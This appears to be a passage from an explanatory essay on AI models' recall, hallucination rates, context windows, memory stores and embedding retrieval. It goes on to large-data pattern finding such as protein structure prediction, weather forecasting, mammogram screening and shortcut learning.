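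The table below gives each outcome as a share of all questions, calculated from the published scores. The 2026 results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised set without the questions that had become too easy. They predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025, first version) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
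| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025, first version) | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026, v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026, v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right but rarely declines to answer. It tried to answer 93.4% of the questions on the first version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Carbon gets fewer right but is far better at declining questions it would get wrong. When it answers, it is right about 13 times out of 14, compared with about three times out of four for Fable 5.1. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of just 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it gets fewer than half of the questions right.

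A low hallucination rate alone is therefore not much of an achievement. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed that the lowest rate on the first version was 1%, by a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model can reach that rate, however little it knows, by declining nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each got 38.8% of the questions right, but Gemma 2 9B gave false answers to 58.67% and Llama 3.1 8B to only 30%, because Llama declined far more often. But declining often would also make a model frustrating to use, as with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini, which each declined about half of the questions on that test.

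Some new models have only moved along this trade-off. When unsure, Claude Opus 5 answered more often than its predecessor did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. But a model can also become more accurate while hallucinating less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher.

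Among models with public weights, larger ones also get clearly more questions right, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. This is consistent with the limited capacity of the weights.

The progress since 2025 is consistent with Kalai's view that models guess less when tests penalize guessing, but it doesn't prove that view, because developers changed many other things over the same period. The models of 2025 also guessed heavily despite instructions not to, so explaining the rule in a prompt is evidently not enough.

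Longer answers give a model more chances to make mistakes. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, tests models in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Without web search, GPT-5.2 Thinking fabricated something in 53.8% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 60%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Web search halved Opus's rate. More reasoning didn't reliably help, because it led to longer answers with more claims. Newer models may do better, but we can't tell by how much from their scores on one-line questions.

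### Compared with a well-read person

Jackson and colleagues didn't give their questions to people, but a rough calculation shows how a person would score. If the 42 topics were equally large, a specialist who knew everything about one and nothing about the rest would get 2.4% right. If the six fields were equally large, someone who had mastered an entire field, such as law or health, would get about 17%. Fable 5.1 gets 68%. No one could study enough in a lifetime to come close, so these models' breadth of recall is superhuman.

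*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) takes Carbon's net score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently accurate. That is a little harsh, because Carbon lost most of the missing 46 points by declining to answer or by giving incomplete answers, and the questions are much harder than what people usually ask. But Carbon still answered about 5% of the questions wrongly after being told to decline if unsure, and Fable 5.1 answered more than a fifth wrongly. People bluff and misremember too, and we don't have human results on the same questions, so it is unclear whether a specialist would make fewer mistakes in their own field than Carbon does.

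## Memory outside the weights: the context window and external stores

A model that can't reliably recall a fact from its weights can still answer correctly if its context window contains the fact, or if the harness copies it there from a file or database. Both the window and these stores can hold exact copies, so the claim that an AGI would never forget looks most plausible for this kind of memory. But a copy is useful only if the system finds the right part when it's needed, and systems can fail to find information even when it is all stored.

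### What attention keeps

For each new token, attention needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recalculating them each time would be very slow, so the software saves them, for every layer, in what engineers call the *key-value cache*. For each token, the number of bytes in the cache is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

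The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of its keys and values. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, a token takes up 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A million tokens take up about 328 gigabytes.

Llama 3.1 70B has these dimensions, and its weights take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision. A million-token cache would therefore need more than twice as much memory as the weights. The text would fit in a file of about 4 megabytes, roughly 1/80,000 the size of the cache. Each conversation also needs its own cache, so a hundred users with full windows would need 33 terabytes of fast memory.

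The keys and values stored in an ordinary cache do not change as the model reads more text. Those of the first token are still exactly the same when the model reads the millionth.

### Saving space, and what gets lost

Some designs replace the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. In the simplest kind, linear attention, each head has a table $S$ of 128 × 128 numbers. For every token, the model multiplies the value by the key and adds the result to the table:

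$$S \leftarrow S + v\,k^{\top}$$

To read from the table, the model multiplies it by a query. If every key has length 1 and the query matches the key $k_i$ of an earlier token, the result is

$$S k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\, v_j$$

The term $v_i$ is the value being looked up, and the sum is interference from all the other tokens. As with edits to stored facts, the interference comes from overlapping keys, and here at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another. The table holds as many numbers as an ordinary cache does for 64 tokens, so at a million tokens it is about 15,600 times smaller, but old entries blur together. Practical versions erase some entries to make room for new ones, and many models combine such layers with a few ordinary ones that keep everything.

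Sparse attention limits how much of the cache each token uses. If a layer attends only to the last 4,000 tokens, the software can delete that layer's older entries, and a name from the first page remains available only if other layers or later tokens retain it. Other designs keep the full cache but select a few thousand entries for each query, which saves computation but not space. The model misses a passage if the selection step ranks it too low, even though the passage is still in memory.

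Compaction shortens the text in the window. An agent that replaces 200,000 tokens with a 5,000-token summary frees most of its window but is left with a fortieth as much text. The model has to predict which details will matter later. According to OpenAI, a summary of software work can omit details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In a long job, later summaries build on earlier ones, so a detail that one omits is permanently lost.

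Deleting the oldest messages is cruder than compacting them, and is partly why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. It also keeps the window nearly full for much of the task, which can slightly impair performance, according to OpenAI. Developers sometimes compact long before they have to. In a web-search test of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic started compaction at 200,000 tokens, although the window holds a million, and allowed the model up to 10 million tokens per task.

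OpenAI introduced another method in Codex with GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes from one window to the next, and the earlier windows remain searchable. If the notes omit a test result, the model can still find it by searching the original text.

### Finding a sentence in a long text

In the easiest long-context test, a model reads a long text containing a sentence such as "The code for the archive door is 4172" and then has to answer a question about the code. The question and the sentence share several words, so the model's attention mechanism can easily match them. Leading models have passed this test on very long texts since 2024.

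Some models still do worse when the sentence they need is in the middle of the text. *BABILong* hides simple facts in long passages from books. *General Decision Models* (2026) used it to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. All three were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle, even in texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

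A harder test, *NoLiMa*, removes the wording shared by the question and the text. The text might mention that Ana lives next to the Louvre, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. The text doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the model has to use what it knows about the Louvre to find the answer. In the same study, all three models became less accurate as length increased on a set of tests that included a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa. On another of these tests, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% with texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% with texts of about 20,000.

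The formula for attention helps to explain why length matters. Suppose the right token's key scores $s$ points higher than every other key in a window of $n$ tokens. Its share of the attention is

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

With a lead of 10 points, the right token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. Similarly, Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind says in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats OpenAI's o3 model* that more attention to one token inevitably means less for others. He recommends leaving out irrelevant text.

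The problem can be overcome, because the lead a token needs grows slowly as the number of tokens increases. To get half the attention, a token needs a lead of 6.9 points among 1,000 tokens and 13.8 among a million. A model can learn to produce such a lead when the wording matches, but this is harder when the match is indirect or other passages look almost the same.

### Keeping track of several items

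*MRCR* tests whether a model can tell such passages apart. In the version with eight "needles", a long conversation includes the same request eight times, perhaps for a poem about rain, with other requests in between. The model must then reproduce one of the answers, such as the fifth poem. All eight poems match the question equally well, so the model has to keep track of their order.

| Model | Version of the test | Shorter texts | Longer texts |
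|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Google's | 84.9% (128,000 tokens) | 26.3% (1 million) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | Google's | 91.8% (128,000 tokens) | 54.0% (1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | OpenAI's | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |

The Google figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and the others from OpenAI's announcement of Astra. The two versions of the test cover different lengths, so it's safest to compare only models that took the same version. Progress was rapid within each version. Early in 2026 a leading model failed most of the time at a million tokens, and by September Astra almost always succeeded at more than half that length.

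### Reasoning over the whole window

*GraphWalks* fills the context window with a list of links between points with meaningless code names. In the easier task, the model lists every "parent" of a given point, meaning every point with a link to it, which takes one search through the text for that point's code. In the harder task, breadth-first search, the model starts from a point and lists all the points a certain number of steps away. The points it finds at each step determine what it must look for next.

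Anthropic published these results in June 2026. The scores, out of 100, combine the share of all correct points that the model listed with the share of its listed points that were correct.

| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | Breadth-first search, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
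| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

Anthropic adjusted the scoring and one of the prompts for its own models and took GPT-5.5's figures from OpenAI, so the gap between the two companies' models is less certain than the effect of input length. At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 almost never missed a parent but still lost points on breadth-first search. Its window contained every link it needed, so it failed to use text it already had.

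The difficulty of a task can matter as much as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, using texts of up to 128,000 tokens for its artificial tasks. Several models did well on the easier tasks, but performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. Most runs had a limit of 16,000 output tokens, so some of the reasoning models may have reached it before they finished reasoning.

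Longer inputs can also lead models to invent more answers to questions about documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.6 lost 7 points and the smaller GLM 4.5 Air lost 20. With more text, models were also more likely to make up answers about people or things the documents never mention.

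The broadest comparison is *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models on a mixture of artificial tasks and realistic work with documents, code and conversations. Extending the tests from a maximum of 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by an average of 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5%, while that of GLM-4.7, running without reasoning, fell by 60.5%.

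These percentages understate the drop at full length, because each overall score averages the results at all lengths up to the maximum. If a model scores 90 up to 512,000 tokens and then falls to 30 at a million, its average is still about 75. But some of the models can't take in a million tokens, so the test cuts out the middle of the text for them. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, so part of its fall from 88 to 47 on MRCR was probably due to text it never received.

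As inputs got longer, scores fell most on MRCR and on finding the right documents for a question. They often fell much less on learning to classify things from examples, probably because many examples contain the same information and a model can miss some and still do well. Good results on artificial tests also didn't guarantee good results on realistic ones. At up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on the artificial tests and twelfth on the realistic ones.

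Kimi Linear, which has a fixed-size memory in about three-quarters of its attention layers, lost 22%, slightly less than the average, so the results don't show that such a memory necessarily makes long texts harder. But Kimi Linear is a small model, and its scores were low to begin with.

### Compared with four items in mind

A person can hold about four chunks in mind. Each may be a whole familiar phrase, so a chunk isn't equivalent to a token, but a million-token window still holds far more. Hardly anyone could recite the fifth of eight similar poems about rain after hearing them all. The newest models are clearly superhuman by this measure. Without taking notes, no one could do breadth-first search on a graph that fills a book either.

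However, people can follow a novel without holding it in working memory, because they store the plot and characters in long-term memory as they read and forget most of the wording. After a year in a job, an employee has heard and read millions of words and can usually recall what matters without going through them again.

A model could reread the whole record for each question if the record fit in its context window. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens and costs $8 per million input tokens, according to The News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. A question about a full window would therefore cost $8, or less if the provider still has the cache from an earlier question. For longer records, or for thousands of small questions, the system needs a store outside the window.

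### One preference on its way through a store

Suppose Maria tells a chatbot in March that she has stopped eating meat. In June she asks, "What could I cook for my brother's birthday?" To use what she said in March, a typical memory system has to store it, index it, retrieve it and apply it.

After the conversation in March, a language model reads the transcript and writes short notes about anything worth keeping, such as "Maria is vegetarian". If she mentioned her diet only while complaining about the food on a train, the model might record the train journey instead. If the system then discards the transcript, it cannot recover the preference. Keeping every transcript prevents this loss but gives the system much more text to search.

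To index the note, a second network turns it into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. This network is trained so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. A database stores the embedding with the note and its date.

In June, the system turns Maria's question into an embedding $u$ and compares it with the embedding $v_i$ of every note. If all the lists have length 1, the similarity is simply

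$$u \cdot v_i = u_1 v_{i,1} + u_2 v_{i,2} + \dots$$

The system copies the most similar notes, perhaps five, into the context window. Maria's question is about her brother and a birthday, so five notes about her family and earlier parties may rank above the one about her diet. In that case, the model doesn't receive her preference, even though the database contains it word for word.

By September, Maria has started eating meat again and says so. If the system adds a new note without marking the old one as out of date, a search may return either note or both. Deleting the old note would prevent this, but the system could then not tell her when she was a vegetarian. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, a test built around this problem. To answer correctly, a system has to combine information from several conversations and avoid using memories that are no longer valid.

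A model may fail to use a relevant note even when the note is in its context window. *UTILMEM* (2026) tests whether models use what a memory contains. Each answer has to draw on several relevant conversations, which are mixed with whole conversations that resemble them in wording and meaning but don't help with the request. An agent can also fail to open its notes. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a case in which the model risked disrupting a meeting because it hadn't checked its memory, which contained a solution.

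Small error rates add up over these steps. If writing, finding, updating and using a preference each independently worked 95% of the time, Maria's preference would correctly affect the answer only 81% of the time.

### Why similarity search can't return every combination

Search by embeddings has a mathematical limit on which combinations of notes it can return, which matters when a question needs several notes at once. In a simple example, each embedding has only two numbers and places a note on a circle, with four notes at north, east, south and west. A query is a direction, and the search returns the two nearest notes. A query pointing north-east returns north and east. No query returns north and south together, because east or west is always closer to the query than one of them. East and west can't be returned together for the same reason, so the search can return only four of the six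 possible pairs.

Embeddings of three numbers would solve this case, because the four notes could then be the corners of a triangular pyramid, where every pair is adjacent. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out how long embeddings must be as the number of documents grows. Suppose there are $n$ documents, each search returns $k$ of them, and every document that belongs in the result must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document that doesn't.

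Every combination of $k$ documents then needs its own query, and any two of these queries must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around each query without any of the balls overlapping. All of them fit inside one large ball of radius $1+\gamma$. With embeddings of $d$ numbers, the large ball has $\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^d$ times the volume of a small one, so there can't be more combinations than that:

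$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

For $\gamma = 0.1$, a search that returns 100 out of a million documents needs embeddings of at least 425 numbers, and one that returns 1,000 documents needs at least 3,296. Web-scale search mostly uses embeddings of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

These are minimum lengths, and practical requirements are higher. Weller and colleagues also adjusted embeddings directly to make every pair of documents retrievable, without requiring the embeddings to represent language. For 100 documents, each embedding needed more than 18 numbers, although the formula's minimum is 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that embeddings of 1,024 numbers could make every pair retrievable for at most about 4 million documents.

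To test real search models, the team built a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct answers. The leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions among their top 100 results. With only 46 descriptions, they still couldn't reliably place both correct ones among the top 20.

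The mathematical limit doesn't explain why the models failed on 46 descriptions. Directly adjusted embeddings solved that version with 12 numbers each, while the real models have 1,024 to 4,096. Training one model on similar questions hardly helped, so embedding models evidently have other weaknesses. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) fits formulas that predict search quality from embedding length and model size.

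A keyword search did almost perfectly on LIMIT because the questions repeat words from the descriptions. When the researchers replaced those words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the small version fell by over 89%, while the score of the embedding model Qwen3 fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once, got every answer right. This suggests using a fast search to pick candidates for a language model to read, although the model would not see any relevant descriptions that the search missed.

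A personal memory is small enough that the formula hardly constrains it. If Maria's store has 10,000 notes and each search returns ten, embeddings of 33 numbers would meet the formula's minimum. Her system is more likely to fail because a note about vegetarian food and a question about a birthday have little in common. A second search for "Maria's diet" could reduce this risk, but only if the model identifies her diet as relevant.

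### Tests over many conversations

Since 2024, researchers have tested complete memory systems with *LoCoMo*, a set of artificial conversations spread over many sessions. The conversations are not very long by today's standards, and a current model can read a whole one at once. *Hippocampus* (2026) puts their average length at about 16,000 tokens, and *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) puts it at about 9,000.

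*LongMemEval* has 500 questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant. According to *MemOps* (2026), it tests five abilities: extracting a piece of information, combining several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. For Maria, a question about a changed fact might ask what she eats now, and one the assistant should decline to answer might ask for the name of a dog she has never mentioned.

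*Beyond Recall* (May 2026) puts the reported scores of memory systems on this test at about 68% to 85%, depending on the model and the version. A system can answer wrongly even when the store holds the information it needs, because it can fail to find a note or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The shorter version of LongMemEval has a history of about 115,000 tokens for each question, or 30 to 40 sessions. This also fits in a current window, so a system can read the whole history without using a store. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that, as windows grow, scores depend more on the model's reasoning and less on memory design. The longer version has about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens, too many for Fable 5.2's window, so it is a better test of storage and search.

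A total score also doesn't show which step went wrong. If a system says in September that Maria is vegetarian, it may have failed to save her change of diet, found only the old note, or found both the old and new notes and used the wrong one. MemOps therefore treats memory as a series of operations on a piece of information over time. It checks whether a system detects that an operation is needed, carries it out, and applies the result later.

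*Beyond Recall* raises a different objection, that every answer in LongMemEval is something someone said in a conversation. A friend who has known Maria for a year might guess that she'd prefer a quiet dinner to a party, even if she never said so. The paper tests whether a system's memory captures how a particular person reasons, and concludes that a system at the top of LongMemEval can score near the bottom on its test.

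## Finding patterns in very large datasets

In popular accounts, an AGI will also find patterns in more data than a person could study. AI systems have done this for years with some kinds of data. A neural network can train on billions of protein sequences or 20 terabytes of weather records, more than anyone could look through. Most of the best results come from specialised systems that can't hold a conversation. The general models at the centre of the AGI debate have only recently begun to do similar work.

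### From raw numbers to features

A neural network receives its data as numbers, and a single number rarely means much. In a greyscale photograph, each number is the brightness of one pixel, and a pixel with a brightness of 90 could belong to a cat or a wall.

Suppose one row of pixels has the values 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90. The network slides a pair of weights, −1 and 1, along the row. At each position, it multiplies the two pixels under the weights by them and adds the results, which gives 0, 0, 80, 0, 0. The output is large only where the brightness jumps, so it marks an edge. It would be the same if the whole picture were 100 units brighter. We call such an output a *feature*, a number that makes something about the input easier to use than the raw values do.

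The next layer takes these features as input instead of the pixels, and can combine edges into corners and curves. Later layers can combine those into shapes such as ears or wheels. By the last layer, a weighted sum may be enough to tell cats from dogs.

Engineers used to design many of these features by hand, but a network learns them in training, just as a language model learns to predict words. If detecting edges helps the network label photographs correctly, some of its weights come to detect edges. Nobody has to know in advance what to look for, so a network can find features that no specialist had thought of. It can also come to rely on features that a specialist would immediately reject.

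### How a protein's relatives give away its shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is easy, but working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or longer. Calculating the shape from the laws of physics has proved very hard even for moderately large proteins, according to DeepMind's 2021 paper *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

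Evolution also provides clues to a protein's shape. Many species have their own versions of the same protein, which differ slightly in sequence but have nearly the same shape. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the field, explains the central idea, which is that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain. In the invented example below, K stands for lysine, which is positively charged, and E for glutamic acid, which is negatively charged.

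| Species | Position 2 | Position 5 | Position 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K | L | E |
| B | K | V | E |
| C | E | L | K |
| D | E | V | K |

Positions 2 and 9 always have opposite charges, which attract each other. If a mutation gave both the same charge, they would repel each other and might spoil the fold, so the versions that survive have usually changed at both places. Mutual information measures how much one position reveals about another:

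$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of species with amino acid $a$ at one position and $b$ at the other. For positions 2 and 9, the pairs K–E and E–K each have a share of 0.5, so the result is 1 bit. For positions 2 and 5, all four combinations are equally common, so the result is zero.

Four species would prove nothing, because close relatives inherit many of the same changes. Correlations can also be indirect. If position 2 touches position 9 and position 9 touches position 14, then 2 and 14 may vary together without touching. Distinguishing real contacts from these indirect correlations takes many sequences and a better method than counting pairs.

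AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a contest in 2020, learned to do this. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* describes it as working in parallel on the aligned sequences, a table of pairs of positions, and the three-dimensional structure. A chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs. The network passes information back and forth between the alignment and the table, and also compares pairs that share a position. If position 2 is close to position 9 and 9 is close to 14, then 2 can't be far from 14. The last part of the network turns the table into coordinates.

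AlphaFold also predicts its own error, giving each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. It learned to do this by estimating how far its predictions were from known structures. A score above 90 usually means that biologists can rely on that part of the predicted structure. A score below 50 may mean that the region has no fixed shape.

The contest, called CASP, has been a blind test since 1994. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that entrants predict structures that laboratories are still working out, and independent judges compare the predictions with the experiments. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. AlphaFold 2 also clearly beat the groups that combined software with human judgement, so AI's ability to predict protein structures has been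 superhuman for six years.

Newer systems have extended it. The research organisation Biohub (2026) trained a language model, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, so its weights already contain much of the evolutionary information. A second network, ESMFold2, uses ESMC's features to predict protein structures. The accompanying atlas contains 1.1 billion of these structures.

Predicting how a protein and a drug molecule fit together is harder. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, says its system IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the cases least like its training data, over 26 percentage points more than AlphaFold 3 (Infobae, *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos*, 2026).

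In November 2026 a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places at the latest CASP, an international competition in predicting protein structures, including first place for single proteins (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's system gathers extra evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of their structures.

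### Forecasting the weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for air movement, heat and moisture, while an AI model learns from past weather. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the cyclone version of the WeatherNext model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute. Its three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and an improvement of that size had previously taken about a decade.

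In a preliminary analysis of 13 Atlantic storms in 2025, the DeepMind model beat the official forecasts made by people at the US National Hurricane Center (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). Its five-day forecasts misplaced storms by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physics model. The analysis left out the European physics model, which is usually a stronger competitor.

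Forecasters still make the final decision. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists choose and blend them (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Brown also pointed out that the AI models trained on a baseline built with physics-based models.

Researchers disagree about how well AI forecasts extreme weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that the leading European physics model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that the AI models were trained on data from 1979 to 2017 and behaved as if weather could not exceed the extremes of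 that period.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, blame much of this on the comparison. The AI models in question give a single forecast and trained on squared error, which rewards predicting the average. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 40 °C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 32 °C. The forecast $f$ with the lowest expected penalty minimises

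$$0.3\,(40-f)^2 + 0.7\,(32-f)^2$$

and that is 34.4 °C. If the local record is 38 °C, such a model won't forecast a new one, even though the chance is nearly one in three. A single run of a physics model shows one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes does.

Wessel and colleagues therefore used 2022 land temperatures to compare ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error score was 25% lower than the European physics ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of that year's heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred.

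For heat, the apparent ceiling seems to come mostly from asking the models for a single number. But the new study covers only one year and doesn't test cold or wind, where the earlier result still stands for the models tested.

### Genes and mammograms

Changing one letter in a human gene can swap one amino acid for another in the protein it encodes, and about 71 million such swaps are possible. When Google DeepMind released its AlphaMissense system in 2023, specialists had classified about 0.1% of them as harmful or harmless. AlphaMissense classified 89%, using thresholds at which it was right about 90% of the time on known cases. If that rate held for all the swaps it classified, about 6 million of its labels would be wrong. Doctors can use the labels to decide which swaps to investigate first, but not to make a diagnosis.

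The evidence is better for breast screening, because the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two ways of reading their mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each image, the usual European practice. In the other, an AI system scored the images and marked suspicious areas, one radiologist read each image, and a second read only the images with the highest scores. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings.

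Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't enough. The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that radiologists missed or that grew fast. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These results show that AI-supported reading was no worse, but the difference was too small to prove it better. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

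### What general models now do

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and WeatherNext, which forecasts weather, can't do each other's tasks. General models can attempt both kinds of problem from a written request. In November 2026 OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would attach to five medically important targets. The model wrote code that generated the shapes. A specialised program then proposed amino acid sequences for them, and other programs helped choose which candidates to make. In total, 35 of the 322 proteins tested in the laboratory (10.9%) attached to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). More than half of the successes were for one target, and another target had only one.

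The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design system, reported higher success rates. OpenAI points out that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and on what they count as binding. In a computer test of building proteins around a required fragment, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

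The internal model is still clearly weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's speciality. It scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. A score below 0.5 usually means that even the overall fold is wrong.

UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models reproduce protein data from their training more than they understand how proteins work. OpenAI's best counterexample is a new shape for which the model proposed two sequences. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. The model is therefore unlikely to have copied a single known protein, but it could still have combined familiar pieces.

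General models have been more impressive with old ciphers. In September 2026 the engineer Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and a poor scan of a coded letter written to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The message has 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. In a simple cipher, each letter of the alphabet always becomes the same sign, so the most frequent sign in a French text probably stands for "e". This cipher gives common letters several signs each. If "e" makes up 15% of the text and has five signs, each sign appears only about 3% of the time and no longer stands out.

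Astra solved the letter in six hours. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, it searched the web and found a historian's partial table for 33 of the signs, which nobody had connected with this letter. The table covered about a third of the text, and Astra worked out the rest from context. Church could be confident in the result because a wrong key would almost certainly have produced nonsense.

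Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). He expects some to stay unsolved for years because there is too little related material to work from. The scholars and hobbyists who had tried before had limited time, and Church thinks AI mostly adds persistence. A person could have solved the 1809 letter in some weeks, but solving most of the list within a few weeks is well beyond what this small community had managed.

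### The right answer for the wrong reason

Training reinforces any pattern that reduces the model's error, even if it is unrelated to the task. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. The network could identify where an image came from with over 99.9% accuracy, partly from the metal markers that staff use to label left and right in the image.

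A rough calculation shows how well this shortcut can work. With 1,000 images from each of the two sources, 340 patients have pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. A program that ignores the lungs and simply flags every image from the first source and none from the second catches 340 of the 350 cases, or 97%. It also raises a false alarm for 40% of the healthy patients.

This is called *shortcut learning*. It goes unnoticed if the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, because the shortcut works there too. When Zech's team tested their networks on images from other hospitals, the networks did significantly worse in three out of five comparisons. More images from the original hospitals wouldn't have helped, since the marker would have predicted the disease in those as well. A trial like the Swedish one is therefore more reliable evidence than accuracy on stored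 images.

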